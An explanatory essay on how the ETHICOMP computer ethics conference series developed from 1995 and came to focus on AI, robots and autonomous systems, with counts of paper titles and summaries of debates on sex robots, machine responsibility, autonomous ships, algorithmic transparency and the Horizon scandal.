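# How the ETHICOMP conferences turned to artificial intelligence, robots and autonomous systems

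## What ETHICOMP is and what it first discussed

ETHICOMP is an international conference series on computer ethics, the study of the moral questions that arise when people make and use computers, including the duties of computing professionals. Terrell Ward Bynum, a philosopher at Southern Connecticut State University, and Simon Rogerson, who taught computing at De Montfort University in Leicester, founded the series in 1995. The conference takes place about every 18 months and typically draws around a hundred people. The twenty-second was held in Lisbon in September 2025, and the next will run from 2 to 4 June 2027, according to Maastricht University's *ETHICOMP 2027*.

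The series grew out of Rogerson's concern about failed computer systems, which he says in *Future vision* (2015) led to his interest in ethics. He had entered the industry in 1972 and worked as a programmer, systems analyst and project manager. When he later taught students from that experience, he came to think that current practice did little to lower the risk of failure, because practitioners focused too closely on the technical problem to notice the social ones around it. Computer ethics, a small field where Bynum already worked, seemed to offer a solution. De Montfort University's *Papers of Simon Rogerson Emeritus Professor of Computer Ethics* recounts that he developed the first ethics module in its computing school in October 1994. The following March, he used the first ETHICOMP to launch a research centre called the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility. According to Times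 Higher Education's *Companies offered ethics advice* (1995), the centre offered to help companies with an "ethical audit" of their information systems, and delegates from 14 countries agreed in principle to build a network of similar centres.

### How a programme comes together

The ETHICOMP Steering Committee oversees the series. Under its *terms of reference*, past and future organisers sit on the committee with nine members elected by people who attended any of the last three conferences.

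The ETHICOMP Steering Committee first looks for a conference host. In its model call for applicants, *calls for future ethicomp example*, it asks for ideas about the conference topic and keynote speakers. The committee and the successful applicant then settle the theme together. In the ETHICOMP Steering Committee (2011) minutes, the members agreed that themes should appeal to broad audiences and cover current issues. The theme they had for the 2013 conference in Denmark was "Vulnerability, Inclusion, Participation".

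ETHICOMP's conference chair normally deals with the keynote speakers and shapes the conference as a whole, while the programme chair writes the call for papers, sets the tracks and organises the review. A track is a themed strand with its own call for papers and its own chairs. Organisers invite proposals from people who would like to run a track, so the ideas come largely from the community. The ETHICOMP Steering Committee's *Minutes Ethicomp SC meeting, Tuesday 7 September 2021* and the minutes that follow it show this process for the 2022 conference in Turku, Finland, whose organisers had five track proposals by early November and ten tracks by mid-December. Some vetting takes place, since the ETHICOMP Steering Committee (2017) warned organisers to "be careful" about it when they called for track chairs, but the committee set no criteria.

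ETHICOMP also has an open track, which at the 2018 conference in Poland was open to papers on "any topic in computer ethics, broadly construed". The same programme had a specialised track on AI at home and in the workplace. Tracks of this kind later became common.

Authors apply with an extended abstract of 1,000 to 1,500 words. ETHICOMP's procedures call for double-blind review, in which neither author nor reviewer knows the other's name. Track chairs recommend acceptance or rejection, and the programme and conference chairs make the final decision. If one reviewer accepts an abstract and another rejects it, the procedures provide for a "soft reject", which gives the author perhaps two weeks to improve and resubmit it. An accepted author normally speaks for 20 minutes and takes questions for ten. Programme chairs may also allow posters and panels. The procedures suggest that track chairs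 consider convening panels themselves, which lets them add a missing subject to the programme without waiting for a paper.

The proceedings contain full papers, which could be up to 8,000 words long in 2018, but many authors never write one. The 2021 conference produced 82 abstracts and 46 full papers, and in 2022 the organisers decided to print the extended abstract when they received no full paper. Anyone who wants to measure what ETHICOMP discusses therefore works mostly with abstracts and titles.

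The easiest way to introduce a new subject is to send a single abstract to the open track, where only the track's chairs and the two officers above them must agree to it. A whole track needs a volunteer and a willing programme chair. A keynote depends mainly on the conference chair, and a theme depends mainly on the host and the committee. Any member of the community may also petition the committee, which must put the matter on its next agenda and reply.

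None of these selection steps appears very strict. For Turku, the organisers accepted 74 of 83 submissions, or 89%, including some they had doubts about, so that these could be debated at the conference. That was a pandemic year in which submissions only just reached the organisers' minimum, so the rate may be unusually high. Still, it suggests that the agenda depends more on what people choose to submit than on what reviewers reject. The submission process has changed little since. ETHICOMP's 2027 call again offers thematic tracks and an open track and limits abstracts to 1,500 words, but a new rule bars authors from using generative AI to write them.

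### The agenda of 1995

The first conference, held on 28–30 March 1995, had no special theme, and Rogerson describes its call for papers as generic. Every later conference had a theme meant to reflect current concerns. In their June article *Cyberspace*, Rogerson and Bynum (1995) grouped the discussion under three headings. "Ethical development" concerned how professionals build systems and whether they involve clients and users. "Ethical technology" meant scrutinising each technical advance before anyone applies it, much as drug companies do with new medicines. "Ethical application" covered organisations' and governments' strategies on issues such as unemployment and the exclusion of the poor from education and medical care as these moved online.

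Southern Connecticut State University's list of talks has three keynotes and 25 accepted abstracts. Walter Maner spoke on whether information technology raises ethical problems of its own, Jacques Berleur on a framework for computer ethics from the International Federation for Information Processing, and Elizabeth France on data privacy in the European Union. No title on the list mentions artificial intelligence, robots or automated decisions.

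Much of the early discussion was about professional duty. Mary Prior of De Montfort argued for a Hippocratic oath for information systems professionals, which would commit them to work for the benefit of human society and against its destruction. Duncan Langford proposed ethics committees for computing research. Porfirio Barroso drafted a code of conduct for people who handle computerised health data in Greece. Two other papers discussed how to fit ethics into the computer science curriculum.

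Access to computing was the other large worry. Jeroen van den Hoven treated information as a "primary good", the philosopher John Rawls's term for things that any person needs whatever their plans in life. Andrzej Kocikowski, writing about Poland, argued that computer ethics would have to allow for local conditions such as national income, the price of hardware and software, and the shortage of computers. Papers on deskilling and teleworking dealt with machines and employment, and are probably the closest on the 1995 list to later arguments about automation.

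In by far the most ambitious talk, published as *The Computer Revolution and the Problems of Global Ethics*, Górniak-Kocikowska (1996) compared the computer with the printing press. She argued that the ethical theories of Jeremy Bentham and Immanuel Kant were responses to the world that printing had made, and that computing would eventually lead to a new general theory as important as theirs. The founders, Rogerson and Bynum, mentioned robots only once in what they wrote that year, in a list with global networks, telemedicine and virtual reality.

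### Counting the early papers

Several researchers have since tried to measure what was discussed at ETHICOMP. At the 2007 conference in Tokyo, Garcia Alvarez, Barroso Asenjo and Dookhony presented *A short history of ETHICOMPs*, which covered the first eight conferences, from 1995 to 2005. They read more than 800 documents from the proceedings, sorted them into forty subject categories, and analysed each conference separately before combining the results.

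They found three stages, each with a different leading subject. From 1995 to 1999 it was the need for ethical and "deontological" guidelines, meaning codes of professional duty. Next came education and continued training, and from 2002 onwards it was the development and promotion of computer science and access to it. Over all eight conferences, access and development had the largest share of papers (11.56%), followed by education (9.11%) and professional guidelines (8.99%). AI was not a leading subject at any stage.

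Only one conference, Gdańsk in 2001, falls between the first and third stages, so the turn to education may reflect little more than who attended. The three leading categories hold just under 30% of the papers, and the other thirty-seven average about 1.9% each, or some fifteen papers over ten years. Papers on robots or intelligent software could have appeared regularly, in one of those smaller categories or across several, without affecting the ranking. The figures therefore show that AI was not a leading subject before 2006, though it may still have been discussed.

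They also found that papers often had little to do with the theme the organisers had announced, and instead followed the general scope of the series. Announcing a theme therefore seems to be a fairly weak way to set the agenda.

Barroso Asenjo also worked with Noain Sánchez on a second count, which covered eleven editions up to 2010. In *Evolución de interrelaciones entre intimidad y vida privada y las nuevas tecnologías*, they sorted 808 papers by the four issues that the management scholar Richard Mason had named in 1986 as the ethical challenges of the information age. Privacy came first with 91 papers, followed by access with 55, intellectual property with 53 and the accuracy of information with eight. Together, these make up about a quarter of all the papers. Mason's scheme had no heading for machines that act or decide, so the count would not have picked up AI as a topic.

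Outside events can take years to affect the programme. According to Noain Sánchez and Barroso Asenjo, interest in privacy peaked in 2004, when authors wrote about government surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 2002 conference had hardly touched the subject, which they attribute to authors wanting some distance from the media agitation. The timetable adds a further delay, since abstracts for the 2018 and 2027 editions were due seven to nine months before the conference.

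The two counts are hard to reconcile, since one is more than 800 documents in eight editions and the other is 808 in eleven. The lower rate, about 73 papers per conference, agrees better with the estimate of 60 to 80 for most years in *Does computing need to go beyond good and evil impacts?* (Connolly and Fedoruk, 2015). The earlier team may have counted items that the others left out. Whatever the reason, it would be unwise to compare percentages across the two studies.

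Connolly and Fedoruk, who taught computing at Mount Royal University in Calgary, studied how ETHICOMP papers argued, whereas the other studies had looked at the papers' topics. They had no public archive of full papers, so they used 125 extended abstracts from 1995, 1996 and 1998 and 159 from 2010 and 2011. A research assistant put the abstracts in a spreadsheet, hid the years and shuffled the rows so that the two researchers would not know which period each abstract came from. They then scored each abstract on six features, from 1 (little focus) to 5 (a great deal). The table gives the average scores they reported for four of these features.

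| Feature of the abstract | 1995–1998 | 2010–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical or philosophical discussion | 2.64 | 2.60 |
| Use of social-scientific approaches | 2.61 | 2.17 |
| Ethical evaluation of a technology's possible outcomes | 1.95 | 2.66 |
| Professional codes of conduct | 1.70 | 1.37 |

The last three changes were statistically significant, but the first was not. Scores for privacy and for emerging technologies also rose significantly. Connolly and Fedoruk conclude that ETHICOMP moved from studying computing as a social scientist would to judging the possible effects of a technology. They suggest that interest in professional codes faded because the codes had been written by then.

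The blind scoring makes this better evidence than an impression of old programmes, but Connolly and Fedoruk report no check on how far the two readers agreed. The sample also includes nothing from 1999 to 2008, so the change could have been gradual or sudden. In their summary, they describe a move to more "philosophic" work, which the flat first row of the table does not support. There was about as much ethics in 2010 as in 1995, and more of it consisted of weighing a technology's likely consequences.

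They regard the shift as a mistake, at least as a model for teaching. Listing a technology's impacts and then applying a moral theory to them assumes that the technology will do what its makers expect, and historians of technology have found that it rarely does. One of the paper's examples is household appliances, which ended up creating more housework, partly because standards of cleanliness rose. They would rather students learned how social conditions shape a technology and held their moral judgments more tentatively. In *20 years of ETHICOMP*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried the paper, Stahl and Ess (2015) were not wholly convinced that computer ethics teaching is as narrow as this criticism implies, though they conceded that it may be where non-specialists teach it.

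Stahl and Ess, who had chaired the 2014 and 2015 conferences, mainly tried to say what set ETHICOMP apart after twenty years. They compared it with two sister series: the conferences of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy, which go back to 1986, and Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry, run by a society formed in 2000. In their view, ETHICOMP tried hardest of the three to involve working computer professionals and make a practical difference, and was the most welcoming to newcomers. They were writing as insiders, and they acknowledged that its practical success is "open to debate". In the same issue, Rogerson judged more bluntly that academia, industry and government had learnt very little together in two decades.

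In 2015, two recent chairs of ETHICOMP wrote that its sister conferences ranged more widely, into areas such as AI and social robotics, while ETHICOMP kept a closer focus on the responsibilities of computer professionals. That distinction now looks dated, and even then people at ETHICOMP were writing about intelligent machines. The chairs' own issue included a plea by William Fleischman to outlaw autonomous weapons and a study by Anne Gerdes of humans and robots in science fiction.

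## How tracks, keynotes and paper titles changed

### Themes, tracks and keynotes

In September 2015 ETHICOMP returned to De Montfort under the theme "20 Years of ETHICOMP: A Celebration", with a separate strand on robots. "Robot Ethics" had three time slots, and "Social Impact of Snowden", about the surveillance Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, had two (ETHICOMP, 2015). Other strands covered teaching, professional ethics and responsible innovation in industry, and none had AI in its name. There was one keynote from academia, one from industry and an invited lecture by Sarah Spiekermann. The programme chair, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, had already written a good deal about robots, so the robot strand may reflect the organisers' interests more than the community's.

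In 2017 ETHICOMP met in Turin together with Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry, one of its sister series, under the theme "Values in Emerging Science and Technology". The joint *Program* had one session called "Robots" and another that combined robots with video games. Wendell Wallach, co-author of a book on building moral judgment into machines, gave the ETHICOMP keynote, and Ciro Cattuto, Herman Tavani and James Moor gave plenary talks. Cyborgs took up more of the programme than robots did, with nine talks in three sessions on wearable and implanted technology.

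The 2018 conference in Poland, whose theme was "Creating, Changing, and Coalescing Ways of Life With Technologies", had fifteen tracks, one of which named AI. Its chairs asked for papers on companion robots, including robotic lovers, and on the "massive job replacement" they expected in work such as loan reviews and drug discovery. The conference had two sessions called "AI Ethics", with five talks in total. Only three had AI in their titles. Of the other two, one was about social robots in childcare and the other about software that records what visitors do on a website.

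None of the three 2018 keynotes was about AI in general. Jarosław Greser spoke on personal data and internet-connected devices, and Alessandro Caleffi on how a company was adopting the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Agnieszka Landowska came closest, with a talk on software that infers people's emotions. Landowska argued that noise, mislabelled data and changes of context easily cause errors in such software, yet the commercial products gave users no indication of how certain a result was.

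For 2020 the University of La Rioja, in Spain, chose "Paradigm Shifts in ICT Ethics: Societal Challenges in the Smart Society" (ICT is information and communication technology). ETHICOMP's *Call for papers* listed fourteen tracks. Yukari Yamazaki of Seikei University proposed one on why and how people should monitor and control "AI artifacts". Paul de Laat of the University of Groningen ran another on the interpretability of algorithms, covering which automated decisions need an explanation and what sort the people affected want. The pandemic moved the conference online. The programme included keynotes on the history of computer ethics, chatbots and cyborgs (ETHICOMP, 2020). Jorge Pelegrín-Borondo and Mario Arias-Oliva, who gave the cyborg keynote, were also conference chairs and had been running the cyborg track.

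La Rioja hosted again in 2021, also online, with the theme "[New] Normal Technology Ethics". Turku followed in 2022 with the question "How do we help solve ethical problems in the field of ICT?" The ETHICOMP Steering Committee had briefly discussed inviting a keynote speaker from Facebook or Google, according to its minutes. Johnny Søraker, an AI ethicist at Google, gave a keynote on scaling up responsible innovation. The University of Turku's *Programme* (2022) lists it alongside a talk by Penny Duquenoy called "Luck and Opportunities". Only seven contributed talks named AI.

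By March 2024, when La Rioja hosted for the third time, 22 of the 58 contributed talks did, but the plenary sessions had not yet followed. The theme was "Smart Ethics: the leading role of ethics in the digital world", and ETHICOMP asked whether technology sold as "smart" deserved the word. ETHICOMP's *Conference Programme* (2024) lists an opening panel on whether we live in a "smart ethical" society and a keynote by Rogerson on digital ethics and the creative arts, neither of which mentioned AI in its title.

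In Lisbon in 2025 both plenary panels were about it. Rogerson chaired the opening one, "AI: panacea or pain?", and the closing one was called "Rethinking Society: Living with AI". The theme, "Shaping Digital Ethics Together", was as general as ever, but the organisers' statement of scope now put AI first and "digital technologies" second. ETHICOMP offered eleven tracks, of which five named AI. They dealt with:

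- human relations in education
- AI literacy
- interpretability and the measurement of ethics
- how AI is changing people and the world
- social networks and the young

AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way or to understand how it affects them. The call for that track cited Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that provide or deploy AI systems to make sure their staff are sufficiently AI literate.

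### Counting the titles

The table below counts contributed talks on six programmes by the words in their titles. It leaves out keynotes, invited panels, a track introduction and one cancelled talk. A title counts under AI if it contains "AI", "artificial intelligence" or a variant such as "GenAI". The robots column includes autonomous systems and self-driving vehicles. A title that names several subjects counts under each of them, but only once in the last column.

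| Year | Talks | AI | Robots | Algorithms | Privacy, data protection or surveillance | Access or digital divide | AI, robots or algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 80 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 11 |
| 2018 | 62 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| 2020 | 99 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| 2022 | 58 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 2024 | 58 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 23 |
| 2025 | 80 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 42 |

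No paper title mentioned AI in 1995, and still only about 1% did in 2017. The share was 14% in 2020, 12% in 2022, 38% in 2024 and exactly half in 2025. Titles mentioning robots became less common, and the only one in 2025 is about sexbots.

Counting papers by title misses a fair number of relevant ones. In 2017 one speaker urged people to stop asking who is to blame "when HAL kills", after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and another discussed Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn the year before. Neither title contains "AI". The 2025 papers that the count misses include one on ChatGPT and health information, one on chatbots in universities and one on deepfakes. Adding such papers would raise the 2017 figure to perhaps four and the 2025 figure to 43 or more, which would barely change the trend. The count may also include papers that have AI in the title but say little about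 it, and that error is harder to correct.

The Lisbon total also depends on which version of the programme one uses. This count uses the overview that ETHICOMP (2025) published on EasyChair, a website for managing submissions. The host's timetable, Universidade Autónoma de Lisboa's *CONFERÊNCIA* (2025), lists talks that are missing from the overview, including one by Stefano Calzati on public value and the EU's digital strategy. Adding a few talks would change the AI share by a percentage point or two.

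The proceedings of the 2025 Lisbon conference, *Ethical and Social Impacts of Information and Communication Technology* (Dediu, Arias-Oliva and colleagues, 2025), published by Springer, collected 51 full papers from 165 submissions. That 31% rate is not comparable with Turku's 89%, because Turku's rate is for abstracts and Lisbon's is for full papers. Lisbon's organisers also told authors to enter the full paper as a new submission, so the 165 may well count many pieces of work twice. The programme had about 80 talks, so the lower rate should not be taken as a sign that ETHICOMP had become selective.

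### Why AI titles multiplied

Part of the increase is a change of vocabulary. Between 2017 and 2022, the share of titles naming AI, robots or algorithms stayed between 14% and 19%, while the share naming AI rose from 1% to 12%. Authors in Turku were more likely than those in Turin to use the term AI for machines that act or decide, but they do not seem to have been much more interested in such machines.

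Relabelling talks on robots and algorithms cannot explain the next rise, because the combined share itself grew, to 40% in 2024 and 53% in 2025, and too few of those talks were left to relabel. The extra titles could still have come from other old subjects, and cybersecurity is the clearest candidate. The word appeared in one title in 2017, four in 2024 and eight in 2025, and half of those eight also named AI. Older subjects took up AI in the track descriptions too. Only five of Lisbon's eleven tracks had AI in their names, but eight mentioned it in their descriptions, including those on cybersecurity, gender and values.

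At least 15 of the 40 AI titles in 2025 concern teaching, students or literacy, which have been ETHICOMP subjects since the beginning. Some of these talks could probably have been given about an earlier technology with few changes, but others, such as a comparison of grades given by instructors and by AI, could not.

Hosts and track chairs also affect the number of AI titles. Eight of the 14 AI titles in 2020 belonged to Yamazaki's track, and without that track the AI share would have been 7% instead of 14%. In Lisbon, AI appeared in 32 of the 53 titles in themed sessions and in 8 of the 27 in open ones. The Lisbon organisers also encouraged newcomers to start with something small, "even with an idea about ethical problems related to AI", and develop it into a paper.

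Two comparisons suggest that this influence is limited. The same university hosted in 2020 and 2024, with Arias-Oliva and Pelegrín-Borondo as conference chairs and Kiyoshi Murata and Ana María Lara-Palma as programme chairs both times, yet the AI share rose from 14% to 38%. The second comparison is between open sessions, where nobody had asked for papers on AI in particular. AI was in 3 of 28 titles (about 11%) in the 2020 open track and in 30% of titles in Lisbon's open sessions. At least two of the Lisbon talks belonged to the track on values, according to the host's timetable, but leaving them out changes the result very little.

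Sessions on cyborgs had nine talks in 2017 and six in 2018, and the 2020 track had five. No title in 2022, 2024 or 2025 contains the word "cyborg", even though the two men who had championed the subject ran the 2024 conference. Their support apparently kept the subject going for a few years but did not persuade other people to continue it.

The remaining possibility is a change across the whole field or outside it, and the timing fits. Authors sent their abstracts for Turku around the start of 2022. Abstracts for the next conference were due in June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But only two titles in 2024 mention ChatGPT or large language models, and neither is among the 22 that name AI. Four of the 22 are about explainability, an older research problem, and others deal with healthcare, the EU's AI Act or factory workers. If ChatGPT caused the jump, it mostly did so by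 drawing people to AI as a subject, or by giving them a reason to present work they had already started.

European policy probably also contributed, and did so earlier. In 2020 the chair of a track on trustworthy ICT introduced it by citing the European Commission's AI strategy and the €21.5 billion attached to it. Researchers who depend on European grants had good reason to take up the subject. All of this evidence is indirect, and counting titles at the sister conferences over the same years would be a better test. Still, a shift in the wider field seems the most likely main cause of the growth since 2022, with the themed tracks adding to it. New labels explain much of the smaller rise before then.

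### What stayed on the programme

Privacy appeared in 9% of titles in 2025, close to its 10% share in 2017, after falling to 3% in 2020. Only two of the seven privacy titles in Lisbon also mention AI, and the other papers cover topics including smart doorbells and cloud computing. A few regular presenters account for some of this continuity. Yasunori Fukuta, Murata and Yohko Orito presented work on how people judge the sensitivity of their data in 2020 and on privacy-related consumer decisions in 2024, and Fukuta returned in 2025 with a paper on how people protect their privacy online.

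Regular participants have also kept other subjects on the programme. Shalini Kesar of Southern Utah University co-chaired tracks on women in computing and on cybersecurity in 2018. In 2020 Kesar ran a track on cybercrime and helped run one on diversity, which its chairs presented as a continuation of the earlier track on women. Lisbon again had tracks on gender and cybersecurity, and the gender sessions included talks on women in Portugal's technology sector and on the gender gap in cybersecurity.

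ETHICOMP still has education tracks, but their content has changed. In 2018 the chairs of "Teaching and Professional Ethics" asked how well prepared computing students and professionals were for the consequences of their work. Lisbon's education track covered how technology affects the relationship between teachers and students, including what may be lost when a chatbot does the tutoring. A handful of 2025 talks, including one on information ethics for business people, still addressed the older question.

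Professional codes, a leading subject of the early conferences, have become less common. The 2017 conference ended with a plenary session on updating the Association for Computing Machinery's code, and two titles in 2024 still referred to a code of ethics, but none in 2025 did. Marty Wolf was an author of both 2024 talks, and at a conference of this size a subject can disappear from the programme when one or two people don't attend.

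Access to computing once had the largest share of papers, but very few titles in the six programmes mention it. The word search found only two matches, both from 2025, and one of those is a talk on AI literacy as "a new digital divide". The search missed a 2018 talk on mobile health systems in less developed countries and a 2020 talk on home technology for people with low incomes, but the subject is rare even when these are included.

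### The call for 2027

The theme for Maastricht is "Tech Shaping Lives". Four of the ten tracks in ETHICOMP's call name AI, a slightly smaller share than in Lisbon. Of those four, two are about education, one is about cybersecurity and one is about methods in AI research. Sven Nyholm, professor of the ethics of AI in Munich, will give the opening keynote, and Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, will give the closing one. Murata and Ryoko Asai will take part in a keynote panel on global philosophy of technology.

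Some tracks now start from doubt about whether to use the technology at all. One is "AI Refusal in Education". Another, "The Politics and Practice of Refusal", covers technology in general, along with its history and the alternatives to it. The title of a third, "The Ethics of Hype and the Hype of Ethics", suggests that its chairs mean to examine inflated claims by ethicists as well as by companies.

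These tracks closely match the local organisers' own work. Katleen Gabriels, who chairs the programme committee, co-authored a 2024 talk called "(Ref)using AI". The organisers of Maastricht University's *‘No & ...’*, a two-day forum on technological refusal in February 2026, described refusal as rejecting one's present relationship to technology while committing to another way of living. They wanted people who say no to explain what should change. Dani Shanley, the vice-chair, gave a talk with Darian Meacham on whether hype can be done responsibly, which is listed in STS Italia's *Panel 11* (2025). Shanley and Meacham grant that hype drives innovation but compare it to a fog over collective judgment. They connect it with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, talk that aims to persuade and cares little for accuracy. The community may have proposed these tracks independently,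 since Rogerson's panel had already complained of AI hype in Lisbon.

In the 2027 call, which set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for abstracts, the organisers banned the use of generative AI to write them. The Lisbon call contained no such rule. The ban matters more at ETHICOMP than it might elsewhere, because reviewers decide on the abstract alone. The 2027 call gives no reason for the ban and mentions no way of enforcing it.

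## What the papers on robots, automated decisions and AI argue

### The case against sex robots

At the 2015 conference in Leicester, Kathleen Richardson of De Montfort University spoke against sex robots. The Daily Dot reported that Richardson had based the talk on a paper, *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'*, which came out that September and ended with a call for a campaign. In it, Richardson responded to David Levy, whose book on love and sex with robots had drawn explicit parallels between paying a prostitute and buying a sex robot.

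Richardson accepts the parallel and objects because of it. She argues that in prostitution only the buyer counts as a person, and the buyer treats the seller as a thing. She quotes men who buy sex, including one who likened it to renting a girlfriend from a catalogue. She also uses the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's work on empathy to argue that the exchange depends on turning empathy off. Because people build their ideas of gender and power into machines, she argues, a robot modelled on prostitution would reinforce the way buyers already treat women and children. She doesn't claim that a robot can be hurt.

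Levy had also suggested that sex robots could reduce prostitution. Richardson replies that dolls and vibrators have had no such effect, and that the share of men who reported ever having paid for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000, while the internet was spreading. This is weak evidence, because prostitution may have grown for other reasons and might have grown faster without the substitutes.

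Kate Devlin, a computer scientist, replied in Goldsmiths' *In defence of sex machines*. She shared some of Richardson's misgivings and agreed that a discussion of gender and sex in robotics was long overdue, but she opposed a ban. Hancock (2020) replied more harshly in *Should society accept sex robots?*, accusing the campaign of promoting criminalisation and objecting to its claims that sex workers and sex robots are alike. Richardson's paper partly answers that second objection, since Levy drew the comparison and Richardson was criticising it, but her argument still depends on the comparison being valid.

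Both sides cited the Greek myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor whose statue came to life. Devlin used it to show how old the idea of an artificial partner is. In *Sex Robot Matters*, Richardson read it as an encounter without reciprocity, inspired by male power over women. The dispute depends on whether people who use such robots go on to treat other people worse, and Richardson's paper includes no study of people who have used them.

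### Who answers for harm done by a machine

Richardson worried about what robots might do to relations between people. Two years later, in Turin, Minao Kukita discussed robots that kill. Kukita titled the talk "When HAL Kills, Stop Asking Who's to Blame" in reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had asked who is to blame when HAL, the film computer, kills members of its crew. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett concentrated on *mens rea*, the guilty mind that the law requires for murder. He thought a machine could in principle have one if it had higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires.

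In an abstract in CEPE/ETHICOMP's *Program for Monday, June 5th* (2017), Kukita concedes to Dennett that it may make sense to call a machine such as a self-driving car responsible for damage, but thinks it is useless to blame it. Following the psychologist Joshua Greene, Kukita assumes that morality evolved because it helped people to cooperate. Holding one another responsible encourages good behaviour and discourages harm, but blame contributes to this only if the one blamed feels guilty and acts differently afterwards, and a self-driving car will not feel guilty. When an accident results mainly from a complex autonomous system, or from several such systems interacting, Kukita thinks that no human is responsible either, so searching for a culprit is costly and pointless. Kukita argues that manufacturers, or society as a whole, should instead compensate the victims and improve the system.

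The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes two ways of dealing with such cases. One is to reconsider what can be a moral agent, as Dennett did, and the other is to rethink responsibility itself, as Kukita mostly does.

Some machines do change their behaviour when corrected, even if they feel nothing, but Kukita already recommends retraining a system after an accident, and calling this punishment adds little. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes a case for punishment on similar grounds, and argues that people who doubt that robots could appreciate reasons are relying on a picture of AI from before machine learning.

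Kukita's claim that no human is responsible is more open to objection. Somebody chose to sell the car, decided how much testing was enough and read the early accident reports. If a manufacturer expects to pay compensation but never to take the blame, it can treat deaths as a business expense. A common objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody could be held responsible for their war crimes. Kukita concedes in the abstract that the proposal may seem to weaken this objection, and maintains that such weapons are unethical anyway, but doesn't give the reason there.

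Another paper in the same programme shows how easily people could deliberately remove human responsibility for an AI. It examines which country's existing law would let the creator of an AI give it the most legal independence. It takes up the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's proposal to house an AI in an American limited liability company, and compares this with British, German and Swiss forms of organisation. Each legal system raises the problem of a company with no human members left. The paper is meant partly as a guide for creators and partly as a warning to legislators, who could close this gap in the law. A victim of such a company might find nobody to sue except the company itself.

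### Robots in the home and ships without crews

At the 2018 conference in Poland, Urquhart, Reedman-Flint and Leesakul placed responsibility on the people who make robots. In *Responsible domestic robotics* (2019), the published version of their talk, they follow a set of British principles under which robots are tools and only humans are responsible agents. They ask what makers of household robots owe to the people who will live with them.

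In their 2018 ETHICOMP paper on robots, Urquhart and colleagues start from the premise that "smart home" devices are preparing the way for robots, so they stretch the word "robot" to cover interactive AI such as Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. They also hold that the makers of smart home devices have repeatedly ignored how people live. Users complain of unreliable equipment and worry about strangers getting into their cameras and locks. Some want machines to take over the chores but not the cooking, because they enjoy it.

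To find out what worried people, they ran an online survey in March 2018, which they advertised on Twitter, Facebook and Reddit and which drew 43 respondents. Asked for two fears about household robots, almost 75% mentioned covert listening, privacy or hacking. Only seven people (16.3%) thought that robots should have any legal rights, and respondents largely treated sentience as the deciding factor. Of the 42 who answered a question about who should control a robot's ethical rules, 78.6% wanted an independent body.

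Urquhart and colleagues were puzzled that 69.8% of respondents would give robots medical or care work, while 54.8% of those answering another question said robots should not look after children or have parenting or care roles. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because that 54.8% was only 17 of 31 people, and many of them may have been thinking of children rather than patients.

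The researchers call the survey a small pilot and conclude that makers should study users' needs directly and design household robots around them. But users' stated concerns are a poor guide to what they will accept. Urquhart and colleagues themselves cite research showing that people buy connected devices despite worrying about privacy. A company that earns money from household data could consult its customers at length and still have little reason to collect less. The survey's respondents seem to have understood this, since so many of them wanted outside control.

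Wang, Cavalcante Siebert and van den Hoven (2020), in *Autonomous Shipping Systems*, applied the design approach to autonomous ships, treating safety, control and responsibility as things to design for. They drew on a task ontology, which is a structured description of the tasks in an activity and how they relate, and on value sensitive design, a method that identifies the values of those affected by a technology and builds them into it. Researchers in human-computer interaction developed value sensitive design in the 1990s, and van den Hoven, one of its pioneers, also joined a panel on its future at the same conference.

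Van den Hoven had already worked with Filippo Santoni de Sio, a colleague at Delft, on the idea of "meaningful human control". TU Delft's *The responsibility gap with self-driving cars* presents the idea as a response to fatal accidents involving Volvo and Tesla cars. In the two philosophers' 2018 account, such control requires that the system respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and that what it does can be traced to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

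Suppose a crewless ship turns to avoid a ferry and hits a fishing boat. The first condition requires that its navigation software gave human life the same weight its operators would. The second requires that a designer, owner or supervisor on shore knew what the software could and couldn't do, and accepted responsibility for using it. A designer who follows this approach tries to make sure in advance that somebody is responsible in cases where Kukita expected nobody to be.

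This seems a better answer than Kukita's, but it works only for situations the designers foresaw. A supervisor on shore may have to take over in a situation that neither the engineers nor the operators expected, and naming that person in advance would not give them real control. It is also unclear how anyone would know that the method had worked. *The Future of Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Hendry and colleagues, 2020), the outline for the panel, lists among its open questions what metrics could show that the method improves computing practice. That is a significant gap after nearly thirty years of work on the method.

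### Horizon and decisions that people cannot check

Decisions made by software raise similar problems even when no robot is involved. In Turin, Paul de Laat, who later ran the 2020 track on interpretability, asked whether transparency could restore accountability when organisations use machine learning to make decisions about people. De Laat weighed four objections to transparency. Publishing the data could expose the people in it, publishing the algorithm could help people game it, and companies could lose a competitive advantage. Even full disclosure might explain little, because the most sophisticated algorithms are opaque to everyone. De Laat concluded that transparency is useful but that organisations should not normally extend it to the general public. De Laat also argued that they should use models people can interpret, or find ways to explain the decisions afterwards.

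The UK Post Office's Horizon system shows what can happen when the people affected by a system cannot examine how it works and the organisation in charge will not. A track at the 2025 conference cited the case, although Horizon was an ordinary accounting system with no AI in it. The Post Office introduced the system, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, from 1999. Bugs made branch accounts show shortfalls when no money was missing. The Post Office demanded the money from its subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

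Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, most of them in cases the Post Office itself brought. Some went to prison, and others lost their homes or went bankrupt. In July 2025 the public inquiry chaired by Wyn Williams reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

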